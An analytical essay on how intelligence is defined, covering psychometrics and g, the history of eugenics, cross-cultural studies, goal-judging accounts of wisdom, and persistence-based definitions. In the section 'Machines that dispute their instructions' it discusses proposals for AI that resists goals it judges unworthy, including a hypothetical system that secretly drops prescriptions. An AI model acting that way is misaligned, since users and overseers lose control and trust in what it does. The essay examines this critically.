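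*g* summarises differences between people, so it doesn't measure how well they do overall. If everybody in a sample gained ten points on every test, the correlations and the share of the variation that *g* explains would stay the same. The statistic also doesn't show why the scores are correlated. Spearman spoke of a "general mental energy", but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review that takes *g* seriously, says that the cause of the pattern is still a mystery.

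### Cave's history of the concept

Cave begins his history with Plato, who proposed that philosophers should rule, a radical idea at the time. A generation later, Aristotle argued for rule by those with reason, defending the existing hierarchy of men above women and masters above slaves. According to Cave, this way of thinking was far from dominant over the next two thousand years. Christian Europe valued piety above mental ability, and rulers appealed to God or their ancestry.

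From the seventeenth century onwards, it came back for political reasons. Republicans wanted something to replace hereditary rule, and Thomas Jefferson wrote of a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Colonial powers wanted to justify conquest, and it suited them to believe the people they conquered lacked the intellect to govern themselves.

Scientists then tried to measure intelligence, at first by ranking races and classes by skull size. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability was inherited and determined people's success in life. He thought that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that society should discourage them from having children. American psychologists in the eugenics movement later turned Binet's test into a way of ranking everybody. Lewis Terman published his revision, the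 Stanford-Binet, in 1916. He predicted that experiments, which he acknowledged had not yet been done, would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Carl Brigham, who had used army tests to rank races, went on to create the SAT, the American college entrance test. Cave writes that Brigham aimed to keep the leading universities predominantly white, and that his work contributed to stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe just as the Nazis were gaining power.

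None of this shows by itself that intelligence tests fail to measure anything. A test's validity depends on its scores, for example on whether people get similar results on another day and whether the results predict what they should. Terman's motives don't affect that. Skull measurement served the same prejudices as the later tests, but it failed because the facts didn't fit. Cave agrees that the ideological use of the concept "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise".

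The history also matters because a scientist who announces the result before doing the experiment gives everyone a reason to check the work. Past harm also affects how much evidence people should demand. According to what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, people should want stronger evidence before they act on a claim when a mistake would be very harmful. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li apply this argument to intelligence research, where mistakes have done serious harm.

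One harmful use of tests bears directly on their validity. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children may do worse later because of the school's decision, and the test will appear to have predicted their failure. Anderson calls IQ a potential "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this reason. Comparing schools that act on the scores with schools that never see them would show how much of the test's apparent predictive power comes from such decisions.

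### A Kenyan village and 97 samples

If values help decide what counts as intelligence, people with different values should define it differently. *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) examines how Luo people in a Kenyan village talk about intelligence. They used four main words, *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*. *Rieko* is roughly knowledge and skill, while *luoro* is closer to respect. Other children, teachers and adults in the community rated the village's children on these qualities. The ratings appeared to fall into two groups, one for cognitive competence and one for social and emotional competence.

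Grigorenko and colleagues then compared the ratings with the children's results on conventional Western ability tests and their school achievement in English and mathematics. *Rieko* was the only one of the four words that correlated with these results, and cognitive competence was the only one of the two groups that did. The tests therefore did not measure the social and emotional side of what the villagers meant by intelligence.

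Even the cognitive side depends on which knowledge one tests. Sternberg (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya on their knowledge of the herbal medicines used there. The villagers regard this knowledge as important for adapting to their environment, but a psychologist writing questions for French schools in 1905 would have had no reason to include it.

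These two studies are small and probably describe the same children. Russell Warne, an American psychologist who defends the importance of *g*, published notes on his own later research through Hypothesis (2019), a service for annotating web pages. In them he concludes that Grigorenko and colleagues' participants were the same people as in another article, with samples of 85 and 86. That article is almost certainly Sternberg's. Warne also reports that Grigorenko and colleagues' table of correlations was "not positive definite", so the usual methods of factor analysis can't handle it. This can happen when some children miss some tests or when one score is the sum of others, but Warne says that nobody has fully explained the problem. He is not a neutral party, but the Luo findings are best treated as evidence about one group of children.

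Warne also objects more generally to studies of folk concepts. He and Cassidy Burningham write that if popular beliefs were evidence about the nature of intelligence, popular beliefs in elves would be evidence of elves. This is a good point about what causes people's test scores, since villagers could easily be wrong about that. It is weaker against premise 3, which concerns what people count as intelligence and why. Asking people is the right way to find that out, just as a survey could show what people mean by "elf".

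Warne was commenting on research into a different question, whether scores on different mental tests correlate everywhere. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) searched for existing data from non-Western countries that had not industrialised. They found 97 samples from 31 countries, with 52,340 people in total. They ran a factor analysis on each sample, using two rules for deciding how many factors to keep. If a sample produced several factors, they analysed those factors to see whether they shared a common factor.

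| Result | Samples |
|---|---|
| One factor straight away | 71 |
| Several factors, which themselves shared one general factor | 23 |
| Unclear or impossible to analyse further | 3 |

On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the variation in scores, similar to the figure in Western samples. Warne and Burningham registered their plan before they saw the data, although they had to change how they searched for studies. Some of the data came from researchers who doubted that *g* was real or important. Warne finds this especially persuasive because those researchers had the most reason to include tests that would not fit the pattern.

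The study has some weaknesses. The median sample had only 170 people, and nearly two thirds of the samples were entirely or mainly people under 18. Fradera, writing about an earlier draft, points out that the rule for when to stop adding factors affects the result, and that finding one factor in every sample doesn't prove it is the same factor each time. The choice of tests also affects the result. The strongest first factor explained 86.3% of the variation, but it came from a sample with only four measures, three of which were written tests of verbal skills. Warne himself comments that such a strong factor was almost inevitable.

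Still, the overall pattern is hard to attribute to anyone's values, and it limits how much the choice of tests matters. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, if a large group of people take two diverse sets of cognitive tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly, and people's rankings hardly change. So if a designer has already decided to test cognitive abilities with a diverse set of tests, swapping one puzzle for another will make little difference.

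But Warne and Burningham chose to look only at cognitive data, so a measure of how respectfully a child treats her elders would not have qualified. Their result is compatible with the Luo study, because cognitive scores may be correlated in Kenya as they are elsewhere, even though people there also use their words for intelligence to praise other things. The result does not support the old rankings either. Warne and Burningham write that their study does not show how levels of ability compare across societies, because that would require proof that the tests work in the same way in each of them.

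### Replacing the word

One way to escape the argument is to stop using the word "intelligence". Spearman did this by choosing the letter *g*. *Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, a paper on the genetics of learning, says that he wanted to avoid the word's many connotations, though the title of his 1904 article begins with "General Intelligence". Today, Warne and Burningham similarly recommend that researchers study *g*, whose boundaries are set statistically, instead of a concept that every culture defines differently.

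Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only part of what intelligence researchers study. A widely used scheme has three levels, from bottom to top: skill at a particular task, such as repeating a list of digits; families of tasks, such as those that use working memory; and *g*. Researchers still disagree about how many families there are and what belongs in each, and replacing the word "intelligence" with *g* does not settle that disagreement.

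A larger difficulty is that people tend to go back to the word "intelligence". Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, a press release about Warne and Burningham's study, says that the data were "96.9 percent consistent with the existence of intelligence". That percentage is the share of samples, 94 of 97, that produced one general factor. The loose wording doesn't affect the statistics, and Warne and Burningham write in their abstract that only some theorists define *g* as general intelligence. But few people outside psychology would care about *g* if they didn't think it was intelligence. A technical term that keeps that connection is still a term of praise and still open to the same disputes. Anderson's argument wouldn't apply to a term without the connection, but such a term would no longer define intelligence.

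*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* similarly stipulates its definition and does not claim to capture what "intelligence" has always meant. It acknowledges that "True Intelligence" is a term of approval and that more neutral names were available, but keeps the name because the contrast with mimicry is the point of the paper.

Alexandrova and Fabian (2021), in *Democratising Measurement*, discuss the same move in research on wellbeing. They accept that scientists can turn a thick concept into a technical term, but they don't think this is responsible when the measure will guide public policy, because it still involves a value judgement that scientists have no special authority to make. They would rather settle it through a legitimate political process, which makes the judgement more legitimate but doesn't remove it. They worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to define "thriving"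 in this way.

### Treating *g* as a summary

A more modest defence treats *g* only as a summary of a table of correlations, much as an average summarises a list of numbers. On this view, *g* doesn't explain the scores or imply that high scores are good.

This works, as long as people keep to it. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes how people came to see *g*, originally a mathematical result about shared variation, as a single, innate cause of the differences between people. *Illusory Essences*, a paper on bias in psychological theories, warns against treating a pattern as an inherent human trait just because studies keep finding it. Its example is sex differences in spatial ability, which studies in the United States and Britain had found many times. Data from 2.5 million people then showed that the size of the difference varied a great deal between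 countries and was related to gender inequality. *g* has now appeared in many more countries than most psychological findings, so the warning applies more to claims about what causes *g* than to claims about how widespread it is.

People also want intelligence tests to help them make decisions, and a mere summary of scores isn't enough for that. It can show that a child's scores are low across the board, but concluding that she needs a different school also requires a view about what schools are for.

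### Neutral readings from a chosen instrument

The best reply is that values guide the choice of a measure but don't affect its results. Somebody decided that repeating digits was worth testing, but whether a particular child repeated seven digits correctly is a matter of fact, and even people who disapprove of the test will agree on the answer.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept much of this. They want ethical values to inform the background decisions, such as which tasks to include and which kinds of validity to look for. After that, they think researchers should use only epistemic values, which concern what helps people reach the truth. Researchers may not falsify records or leave out inconvenient data for the sake of justice. The argument therefore supports the claim that values enter through the choice of a measure, but gives no reason to think that every score is partly a moral verdict.

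However, someone has to set a threshold before a score can be used to make a decision. A school that uses a test to assign extra help has to choose a cut-off. If it is too low, some children who need help won't get it, and if it is too high, the school will label children who are doing fine. The school can use statistics to estimate how many mistakes of each kind to expect, but not to decide which kind is worse.

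The reply also depends on the kind of definition. Fradera mentions that in Zimbabwe people consider it socially intelligent to care for relatives before friends or strangers. A test of social intelligence that asked whom to help first would have no correct answer until somebody decided what people owe their families, so values would affect the reading itself. A test of repeating digits doesn't have this problem. Readings can be neutral when the definition ranks no goals or ways of acting, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, but not when good judgement about what to do is part of what the test measures.

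### Crane's objection to a single scale

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind, draws a more radical conclusion from the same starting point. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he says that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. Calling people intelligent is a judgement of how well they think. He therefore rejects the idea, which he finds among many AI researchers, that intelligence has a hidden nature that science could discover and engineers could then build into a computer. He accepts that there are facts about human cognitive capacities, but denies that there is a further fact about what intelligence in general is. He also denies that there is a single scale with a brilliant philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

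On Anderson's argument, a measure chosen because of people's values might still pick out something real. Crane thinks there is no general thing to pick out, and he calls the use of "intelligence" for performance on IQ tests "a narrow stipulation". That description fits the name, which psychologists chose for certain scores, but not the finding that people who know more words also tend to be better at visual puzzles.

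A concept can also be evaluative and still leave science something to discover about it. Health is evaluative, and physiologists have learned a great deal about why people lose it. Crane could answer that they study kidneys and lungs, not health in general. That answer is more convincing if the capacities behind intelligent behaviour turn out to be as separate as kidneys and lungs. For human beings this remains open, because the existence of *g* is unexplained.

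His argument about the scale is stronger. *g* describes how people differ on tests that people can take, and provides no way to place a bacterium, an octopus or a computer program among them. To compare such different things, someone has to choose the tasks and how much each one counts, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

But comparisons don't always need a universal scale. If one system did better than another at every task anybody cared about, it would rank higher however people weighted the tasks. A machine that surpassed every human in this way could reasonably be called superintelligent, even if nobody could say how far it was above a bacterium. Crane's objection is stronger in ordinary cases, where one system is better at proofs and another at calming an angry customer, and which is more intelligent depends on what somebody wants done.

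## Intelligence as good judgement about which goals to pursue

Crane says that calling people intelligent is a judgement of how well they think. People think about which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them, and some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers want the definition of intelligence to cover both.

### Aristotle and Hume

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to the target a person has set. If the target is noble, the cleverness deserves praise, but if it is bad, the cleverness is "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. A doctor and a poisoner may know equally well what a dose will do, so both are clever, but the poisoner cannot be practically wise because his goal is bad.

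Practical wisdom, however, depends on virtue to find the right target. Aristotle writes that "virtue makes us aim at the right mark", while practical wisdom makes us take the right means. By virtue he means a settled good character, which people acquire through upbringing and practice. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best, and he thinks wickedness distorts that view, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. Good impulses also need practical wisdom. He compares a person who has them without it to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily.

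Legg and Hutter's definition measures something close to cleverness. So do the definitions of human and artificial intelligence proposed in *Defining Intelligence*, which emphasise "maximal capacity for completing novel goals successfully". The word "novel" excludes routine success, but successfully carrying out a new kind of fraud would still count.

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, denied that reason could set our goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* links goal-neutral definitions in AI to his remark that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" meant desires and feelings. A thirsty woman can use reason to work out where the well is and that someone has poisoned it. Knowing about the poison will probably stop her drinking, but only because she wants to live. Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable, in a loose sense, only if it rested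 on a false belief or led someone to choose means that wouldn't work. He could still condemn the poisoner as cruel, because he thought moral judgements came from feelings of approval and disapproval, but he would not have called the poisoner's goal a mistake in reasoning.

Aristotle and Hume agree that nobody gets a good goal from calculation alone, but they disagree about whether someone with a bad goal has made an error. Aristotle thinks wicked people are deceived about what is best, whereas Hume thinks they can have all their facts right. Anyone who wants having good goals to count as part of thinking well, and not just as part of being decent, has to agree with Aristotle that people with bad goals have made an error.

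### Consistent, reflective or good

"Good judgement about goals" can mean that an agent's goals fit together, that the agent has examined them, or that they are morally good.

Consistency is the easiest of these to define without moral language. An agent's preferences are inconsistent if they form a cycle. Suppose a trading agent prefers cola to lemonade, lemonade to water and water to cola, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with a case of cola and pays $1 to swap it for water, $1 to swap the water for lemonade and $1 to swap the lemonade for cola. It now has the case it started with and $3 less. The agent has failed by its own standards, and we can see this without a view about right and wrong. But consistency doesn't require much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal can't conflict with the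 agent's other final goals, because the agent has no others.

Reflection requires an agent to represent its own goals, work out what pursuing them would involve, compare them with everything else it knows and cares about, and revise any that fail the comparison. For example, a law student might realise that he is studying law only to impress an uncle whose opinion he no longer values. He has found a goal that nothing else he wants supports. He hasn't chosen bad means, since he is passing his exams, and his preferences needn't be cyclic. The standard for revising goals comes from the agent's own beliefs and wishes, so Hume could accept most of this account. For the same reason, a committed torturer might reflect for years and find no goal to revise.

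Judging whether goals are morally good, rather than consistent or well considered, requires a moral premise. Suppose that one biologist wants to cure malaria and another wants to spread it. They are equally skilled, know the same facts, have consistent goals and have reflected for equally long, so every test of consistency or reflection gives them the same result. A definition that rates the first biologist as more intelligent therefore needs a further moral premise, which almost everybody accepts, that curing malaria is better than spreading it.

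Immanuel Kant held that reason itself commits every rational agent to moral requirements, so the biologist who wants to spread malaria must have reasoned badly somewhere. If Kant was right, enough reflection would lead to good goals, and a definition of intelligence wouldn't have to mention them. But philosophers have disputed his argument for more than two centuries, so a definition that relied on it would take sides in moral philosophy.

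Psychologists who study wisdom also disagree about whether it has moral content. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares several theories of wisdom. The wise reasoning model lists intellectual humility, perspective-taking, the integration of perspectives and flexibility, but no moral goal. The Berlin wisdom model includes "value relativism", which means allowing for differences in people's values. Robert Sternberg's balance theory, by contrast, requires people to use their knowledge and skills for the common good.

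### Knowing the limits of one's knowledge

Johnson and colleagues' own account is mainly about reflection. They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve. Sometimes the values at stake don't fit on one scale, or the decision will change what the person wants. In other cases nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is too far from anyone's experience. People manage such problems with rules of thumb and with stories about what might happen, but these often conflict, so people also need metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct their own thinking.

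One of Johnson and colleagues' examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both sensible rules, and Daphne's skill is seeing which one applies. She has to recognise what she doesn't know, ask for another perspective, check whether her colleague's knowledge fits this patient, and be willing to defer. In a May 2025 version of the preprint, Johnson and colleagues write that AI systems are poor at this and often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance.

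Most of these skills would help an agent achieve any goal. In another of the examples, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what might have caused it. This would help him whether or not the candidate deserved to win. A fraudster also needs to see an offer from his victim's perspective and to know when he is out of his depth.

Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could turn a wise AI to malicious ends. They are fairly hopeful, because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But this correlation is among humans, who also feel shame and guilt, and Johnson and colleagues say these emotions help keep people cooperating. A machine trained only in wise metacognition might not share the concern for others.

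Johnson and colleagues also suggest aligning AI with the right strategies "rather than to the 'right' values", since people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, under which a system doesn't act if the action risks harm according to any one of several human norms. This is sensible when the harm would be irreversible, but it is not neutral, because it treats causing harm as worse than failing to help and lets the most restrictive norm block an action. A hospital system that followed it strictly would hesitate over every blood transfusion, because some people's religion forbids them. They add that the system must learn what the conflicting perspectives are and avoid overconfidence. That would help it recognise that a particular patient has no such objection, but somebody still has to decide when the system should act despite the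 bias.

### The common good and compassion

Sternberg includes a moral goal in his definition of intelligence, which he calls adaptive intelligence. According to Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024), he sees intelligence as a combination of creative, analytical and practical intelligence with wisdom. People use these to generate, evaluate and apply ideas, and to strive for an ethical common good. In his balance theory of wisdom, this striving involves balancing one's own interests against those of other people and of society, and the short term against the long term. A wise person draws on positive ethical values, and adapts to her surroundings, changes them or chooses new ones.

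If a fishing captain invents a net that can empty a bay in one season, works out where to cast it and persuades her crew to try it, she has been creative, analytical and practical. Under a goal-neutral definition, emptying the bay is a mistake only if it prevents her from getting something she wants, such as fish to catch next year. If she plans to sell the boat in the autumn and move away, it may not be a mistake. On Sternberg's account, it still counts against her intelligence, because the other families on the bay will have nothing to catch.

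City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*, a summary of scholars' views for a 2026 conference, reports a proposal for a "Mencian test" of machine intelligence by Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. The test would look for compassion and responsiveness to others, whereas the Turing test examines conversation. It is named after Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, who argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that this would not come from a wish to please the child's parents or gain a good reputation. Bai doubts that any rulebook, however large, could replace the practical wisdom and moral feeling that people develop by dealing with one another.

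Bai acknowledges that an AI which recognised suffering and gave the perfect compassionate response might only be simulating moral intelligence. A tester could make helping interfere with whatever goal the system had, and hide that anyone was watching. If the system still helped, that would be some evidence that it was not helping merely as a means to that goal, but the tester would not know whether it felt anything. So the Mencian test could work if compassion means being reliably moved to help, but perhaps not if it means having a certain feeling.

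Bai also points out that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, never decided that playing Go mattered, because its objective was given to it. People don't choose many of their goals either. No child decides that food matters, and some children learn Go because a parent signed them up. The important difference is that the child can later reflect on whether Go is worth the time and give it up.

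Another Confucian account accepts that machines can have virtues. Li (2026), in *Uma diferença fundamental entre seres humanos virtuosos e sistemas de IA robótica*, argues that an AI robot's virtues are specific to the goals it was built for, whereas humans also aim to live a virtuous life as a whole. A care robot might be patient and gentle, for example, but a nurse also has to decide whether to stay late with a patient or go home to a sick daughter. The contrast fits a care robot better than a general-purpose model, which people may ask for advice on that kind of decision.

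All these moral accounts have to explain how a criminal can be brilliant. Most people would call a fraudster who fools every auditor for ten years brilliant, and nobody hears "brilliant criminal" as a contradiction. Sternberg can reply that the fraudster is highly creative, analytical and practical but lacks wisdom, so he is intelligent in most respects but not all.

People also sometimes criticise goals in the language of intelligence. Attard-Frost, in *Queering intelligence*, notes that Alan Turing thought someone might be able to build a machine that enjoyed a dessert, but called any attempt to do so "idiotic". Attard-Frost infers that, by the same reasoning, it would be idiotic for a person to enjoy dessert unless the pleasure had some economic use. That is a stretch, because Turing was judging the attempt to build the machine, not the pleasure. But he was still criticising a goal, however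 skilfully the engineers might pursue it. Ordinary usage therefore supports both kinds of definition and can't settle the dispute.

A more practical worry is that people would lose a word for dangerous competence. The paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous if people refused to call it intelligent, and they would still need a name for its ability to outwit them. Aristotle's "cleverness" would do, and AI researchers already use "capability". The loss is therefore small, provided nobody combines skill and goodness into a single score. If a test gave one system 90 for skill and 10 for judgement about goals, and another system 50 for each, both would average 50, but the first could do far more damage. People who include goals in the definition could avoid this problem by reporting the two scores separately.

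### Whose values decide

If intelligence includes having good goals, somebody has to say which goals are good, and there is reason to worry about who that will be. Cave traces how powerful groups have used claims about intelligence to justify ruling over others. A definition with moral content would let them describe the people they ruled as bad judges of what is worth wanting, as well as poor reasoners. Even well-meaning people disagree about the common good. Johnson and colleagues ask whether it means the average of human well-being, its total, or the good of the whole biosphere.

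Attard-Frost's chapter defines intelligence as "value-dependent" cognitive performance (though *Unsocial Intelligence* gives the phrase as "value-laden"). The definition doesn't rank goals itself, since the chapter calls it "normatively agnostic". Whether an activity counts as intelligent depends on the audience measuring it, the values they measure it by, and the context. Anyone applying the definition has to ask which cognitive activities are involved, which values and rules influence them, and how people measure the result.

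For a customer service chatbot, a conventional test would measure how well it solves customers' problems. Attard-Frost would also examine the values and abilities of the customers, the designers and everyone else who helps decide what counts as good service. Under this definition, a chatbot that talked customers out of refunds could be intelligent by the standards of a manager who wanted to save money and unintelligent by those of the customers. The definition makes it harder to present the manager's standard as the only one, but it gives no reason to prefer the customers' standard.

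Attard-Frost also argues that an activity can look intelligent in a narrow context and self-destructive in a broader one. One example is people who automate military decisions until the process is too fast and complex for them to control reliably. If those people wanted to stay in control, they have failed by their own standard. The criticism is powerful because it does not depend on a moral premise.

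*Unsocial Intelligence* offers a political answer, drawing on the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson. Dewey and Anderson treat democracy as a form of social intelligence, in which people bring conflicting interests into the open, try solutions and revise them after seeing the consequences. Anderson's example comes from a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the local forests, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had household work. Excluding women made the groups less fair and less efficient.

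The forest example is persuasive partly because the efficiency argument would convince someone who cared only about the trees. A group that wants to manage a forest well should listen to the people who use it most. Fairness is a separate matter, and a vote can't guarantee that the forest will be managed well or fairly. Democratic procedures do help settle who has the authority to decide and give people a way to correct mistakes, but the decision is still a moral one.

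### Machines that dispute their instructions

*Unsocial Intelligence* extends the case for dissent to machines. It uses "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever goals an agent has, and treats this as another name for the orthogonality thesis. The two differ slightly, because the instrumentality thesis is about what intelligence is, while the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. So someone could deny that the paperclip maximiser is intelligent and still fear that engineers might build it.

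As an alternative, *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could be a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability would judge the goals people assigned to it and, if it found them not worthwhile, would consider whether and how to resist. The paper contrasts "completely subservient" machines with ones that can "collaborate with humans in determining what goals are worth pursuing". This definition adds reflection to goal achievement. It may also add moral judgement, depending on whether a goal must be worth pursuing by the agent's own standards, the user's or those of morality.

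A machine that judges its users' goals may also override them. A pharmacy system that judged contraception to be wrong might drop prescriptions for it without telling anyone. In *童世骏：人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻*, an essay on AI and human dignity, Tong (2026) argues that AI should be a person's assistant, or at most an agent acting for them, but never their master. Giving the machine human values might not solve the problem. In *What's left for us after AI?*, Bertrand (2026) reports that the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang thinks this "may very well be a suicidal mistake". One possible reason for concern is that human values include loyalty to one's own side, and a machine might learn that along with compassion.

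A definition of intelligence can include the ability to judge a goal without including a willingness to act against it. An interpreter who thinks her client is making a foolish offer can tell him so during a break and still translate it faithfully. Nobody would think her less intelligent for that, because her role determines what she is entitled to do, however good her judgement is. A machine could likewise object openly and leave the decision to its user. Russell's proposed machines, which remain unsure what people want, would also have a reason to ask before acting.

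Developers may not be able to keep judgement and action apart in practice. Training that makes a system better at finding fault with goals might also make it more inclined to act on its objections, and only experiments could show how often that happens. The wording of the definition also matters, because a developer who counts successful resistance to bad instructions as intelligence may score a system that resists secretly and effectively above one that merely objects. If the developer counts only the quality of the judgement, resisting secretly would not raise the system's score.

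Even a machine that always leaves the final decision to its users could weaken their judgement if they stopped exercising it. Johnson and colleagues ask whether people who rely on wise AI might hand over the work of monitoring their own thinking and become less wise. Paul Scherz, who works on technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame, makes a similar point. According to City News Service's summary, he says repeated practice at work can develop judgement, patience and responsibility, so automation that removes the practice may make those qualities harder to develop. Users who always accept the machine's advice may lose the ability to tell when they should overrule it, even though they still have the authority to do so.

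## Intelligence as sensing, modelling and coordinating over time

On Sternberg's account, the fishing captain is less intelligent for emptying the bay and moving away because her neighbours will have nothing to catch. Under a newer family of definitions, she can also count as less intelligent, but because the fishery doesn't survive. On these definitions, a system is intelligent to the extent that it senses its current state, models what will happen next, coordinates its parts, and does all this over a long enough span to keep going. Most come from scientists who want a definition that fits bacteria and societies as well as people.

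### A fishery with ten boats

Suppose a bay can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of fish and starts full. Whatever the boats leave grows by a quarter before the next season, up to that limit. If they take 200 tonnes, the remaining 800 grow back to 1,000, so they can take 200 tonnes every season for ever.

This plan works only if somebody keeps track of the stock. Suppose a disease reduces it to 900 tonnes and nobody notices. The boats take their usual 200, and the remaining 700 tonnes grow to only 875. The shortfall rises from 100 tonnes to 125 and keeps growing by a quarter each season. Ten seasons after the disease, 69 tonnes are left. If somebody had counted the fish, the boats could have taken 100 tonnes for one season, and the stock would have recovered completely.

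Counting fish isn't enough without a model of how stocks grow. A crew that knew about the disease but believed the bay's stock always recovered by spring would have taken 200 tonnes anyway.

The boats also have to coordinate. If ten boats share the catch equally and one captain leaves an extra tonne in the water, it may grow to 1.25 tonnes, but she will get only an eighth of a tonne back. She loses out even if she cares about next season's fish as much as this season's. Even if all ten captains understood the fishery perfectly, they could still empty it unless they agreed on a quota of 20 tonnes each and enforced it.

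### How far ahead to look

Now suppose that one owner controls all ten boats, counts the fish accurately and knows how they grow. Whether she preserves the stock depends on her discount factor, γ (gamma), which is how much she values a tonne next season compared with a tonne now. Taking everything yields 1,000 tonnes once. Taking 200 tonnes a season for ever is worth

200 + 200γ + 200γ² + … = 200/(1 − γ)

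At γ = 0.75, restraint is worth 800 tonnes, so stripping the bay is better. At γ = 0.9, restraint is worth 2,000 tonnes, so it is the better plan. The two plans are equally good at γ = 0.8, because a tonne left in the water becomes 1.25 tonnes, which is worth 1.25γ tonnes to her today. That is more than one tonne only if γ is above 0.8.

The threshold therefore depends on how fast the stock grows as well as on the owner. If it grew by only 5% a season, the largest steady catch would be about 48 tonnes and the threshold would be about 0.95. An owner with a discount factor of 0.9 would preserve the fast-growing stock and wipe out the slow-growing one.

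A fixed end date causes a different problem. An owner who doesn't discount but plans for exactly ten seasons will take 200 tonnes in each of the first nine and all 1,000 in the last. That gives her 2,800 tonnes, compared with 2,000 if she took 200 every season. Planning for a hundred seasons only postpones the final harvest. But if she makes a new ten-season plan every year, she never reaches the last season, so she never strips the bay.

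Planning over a longer span keeps the planner from ignoring losses that she herself will suffer later. It doesn't correct a bad count or a wrong model, and it doesn't stop ten captains from racing one another. It may not even save the fish. If the owner could sell the whole stock and earn 30% a season on the money, she would have the equivalent of 300 tonnes a season for ever instead of 200. A patient owner would then gain by stripping the bay, because her income would continue after the fish were gone.

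A longer time span also doesn't bring in anyone else's interests, because the calculation includes only tonnes of fish, not who eats them. The owner could take 200 tonnes a season indefinitely while armed guards kept the villagers away from the water.

### Predicting and influencing one's future

In *What Is Intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". He added in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that we model the world, ourselves and others so that we can get on more successfully and persist through time. One of his examples is an airline's email asking which meal you would like on next week's flight. To answer it, you have to imagine yourself on the plane and compare how each choice would feel.

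The idea that brains exist to predict is much older than Agüera y Arcas's book, but he thinks large language models have given it powerful support. His team built the software that suggests the next word on Android phones, and he was surprised when much larger systems trained on the same task began to solve word problems. This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce other abilities, but weaker evidence about brains, because different mechanisms can do the same job. As he points out, insects and birds both fly, with wings made of completely different materials.

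Prediction alone would be an odd definition of intelligence, because someone who accurately forecasts a flood but doesn't act on the forecast gains nothing from it. This is why the definition needs the word "influence". But to influence the future, one has to prefer some futures to others. In an interview with the Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, Agüera y Arcas describes the brain as predicting the possible futures that depend on one's own actions and "picking the better future". For the owner with a discount factor of 0.75, the better future is the one with an empty bay.

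Persistence could be the standard for "better". Agüera y Arcas thinks life arises through selection for the ability to persist by growing, healing or reproducing. His team filled a computer with thousands of random strings of code, which did nothing at first, and let them interact. Eventually some strings began to copy themselves, and this made them last. He regards this as the origin of purpose. The experiment helps explain why the things around us tend to behave as if they were trying to last, but it gives no reason to think that lasting is worth wanting.

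### The cognitive light cone

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) starts from a definition attributed to the psychologist William James, in which intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. The agent need not be aware of the goal, which can be a setpoint like the temperature on a thermostat. An agent's cognitive light cone is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, borrowed the term from physics, where an event's light cone is the region of space and time that it can affect or be affected by.

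A bacterium tracks the concentration of sugar around it. A person can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the next century, beyond her own lifetime. Groups of cells fall in between. A single cell maintains conditions across a few thousandths of a millimetre and remembers or anticipates a few minutes. But cells that share electrical signals can work towards a much larger goal, such as regrowing the limb of an injured axolotl, a kind of salamander.

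Experiments with cells are the best evidence in this literature that coordination can be flexible. In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. When biologists produce newts whose cells have extra copies of the genome, the cells are larger and fewer of them form the tubule. If the cells are enormous, a single cell bends round on itself and leaves the same hollow in the middle. The tissue reaches the same result by a different method, as James's definition requires. It is hard to deny that the tissue corrects itself towards a particular shape, even if one declines to call this intelligence.

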